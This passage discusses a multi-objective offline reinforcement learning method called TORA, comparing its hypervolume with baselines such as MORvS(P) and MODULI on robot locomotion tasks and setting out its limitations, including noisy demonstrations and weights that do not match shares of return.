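TORA reaches 98% to 99% of the behaviour policy's hypervolume, so it covers most of the front without any preference labels. It beats the baselines that also train without preference weights on three robots and scores slightly lower on Swimmer. The preference-conditioned MLP, MORvS(P), scores higher than TORA on every robot except Walker2d, and MODULI scores higher on all four. Li and colleagues also plot TORA's fronts against MODULI's and find them largely similar, though TORA's is slightly worse on Ant. They suspect that MODULI benefits from being trained on nearly the same preferences it is tested on.

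TORA has no preference labels to overfit, so it might have an advantage on the Shattered and Narrow datasets, but the experiments don't include them. Its planner still needs examples of the movements that a compromise between objectives requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method performs poorly with noisy demonstrations, and they report no results on amateur data.

They also don't measure whether users get the trade-off they request. TORA's comparisons record which segment earned more but not by how much, so doubling every energy reward would leave the labels unchanged. A weight of 0.3 on speed therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed share of return, and the resulting robot needn't earn 30% of its return from speed.
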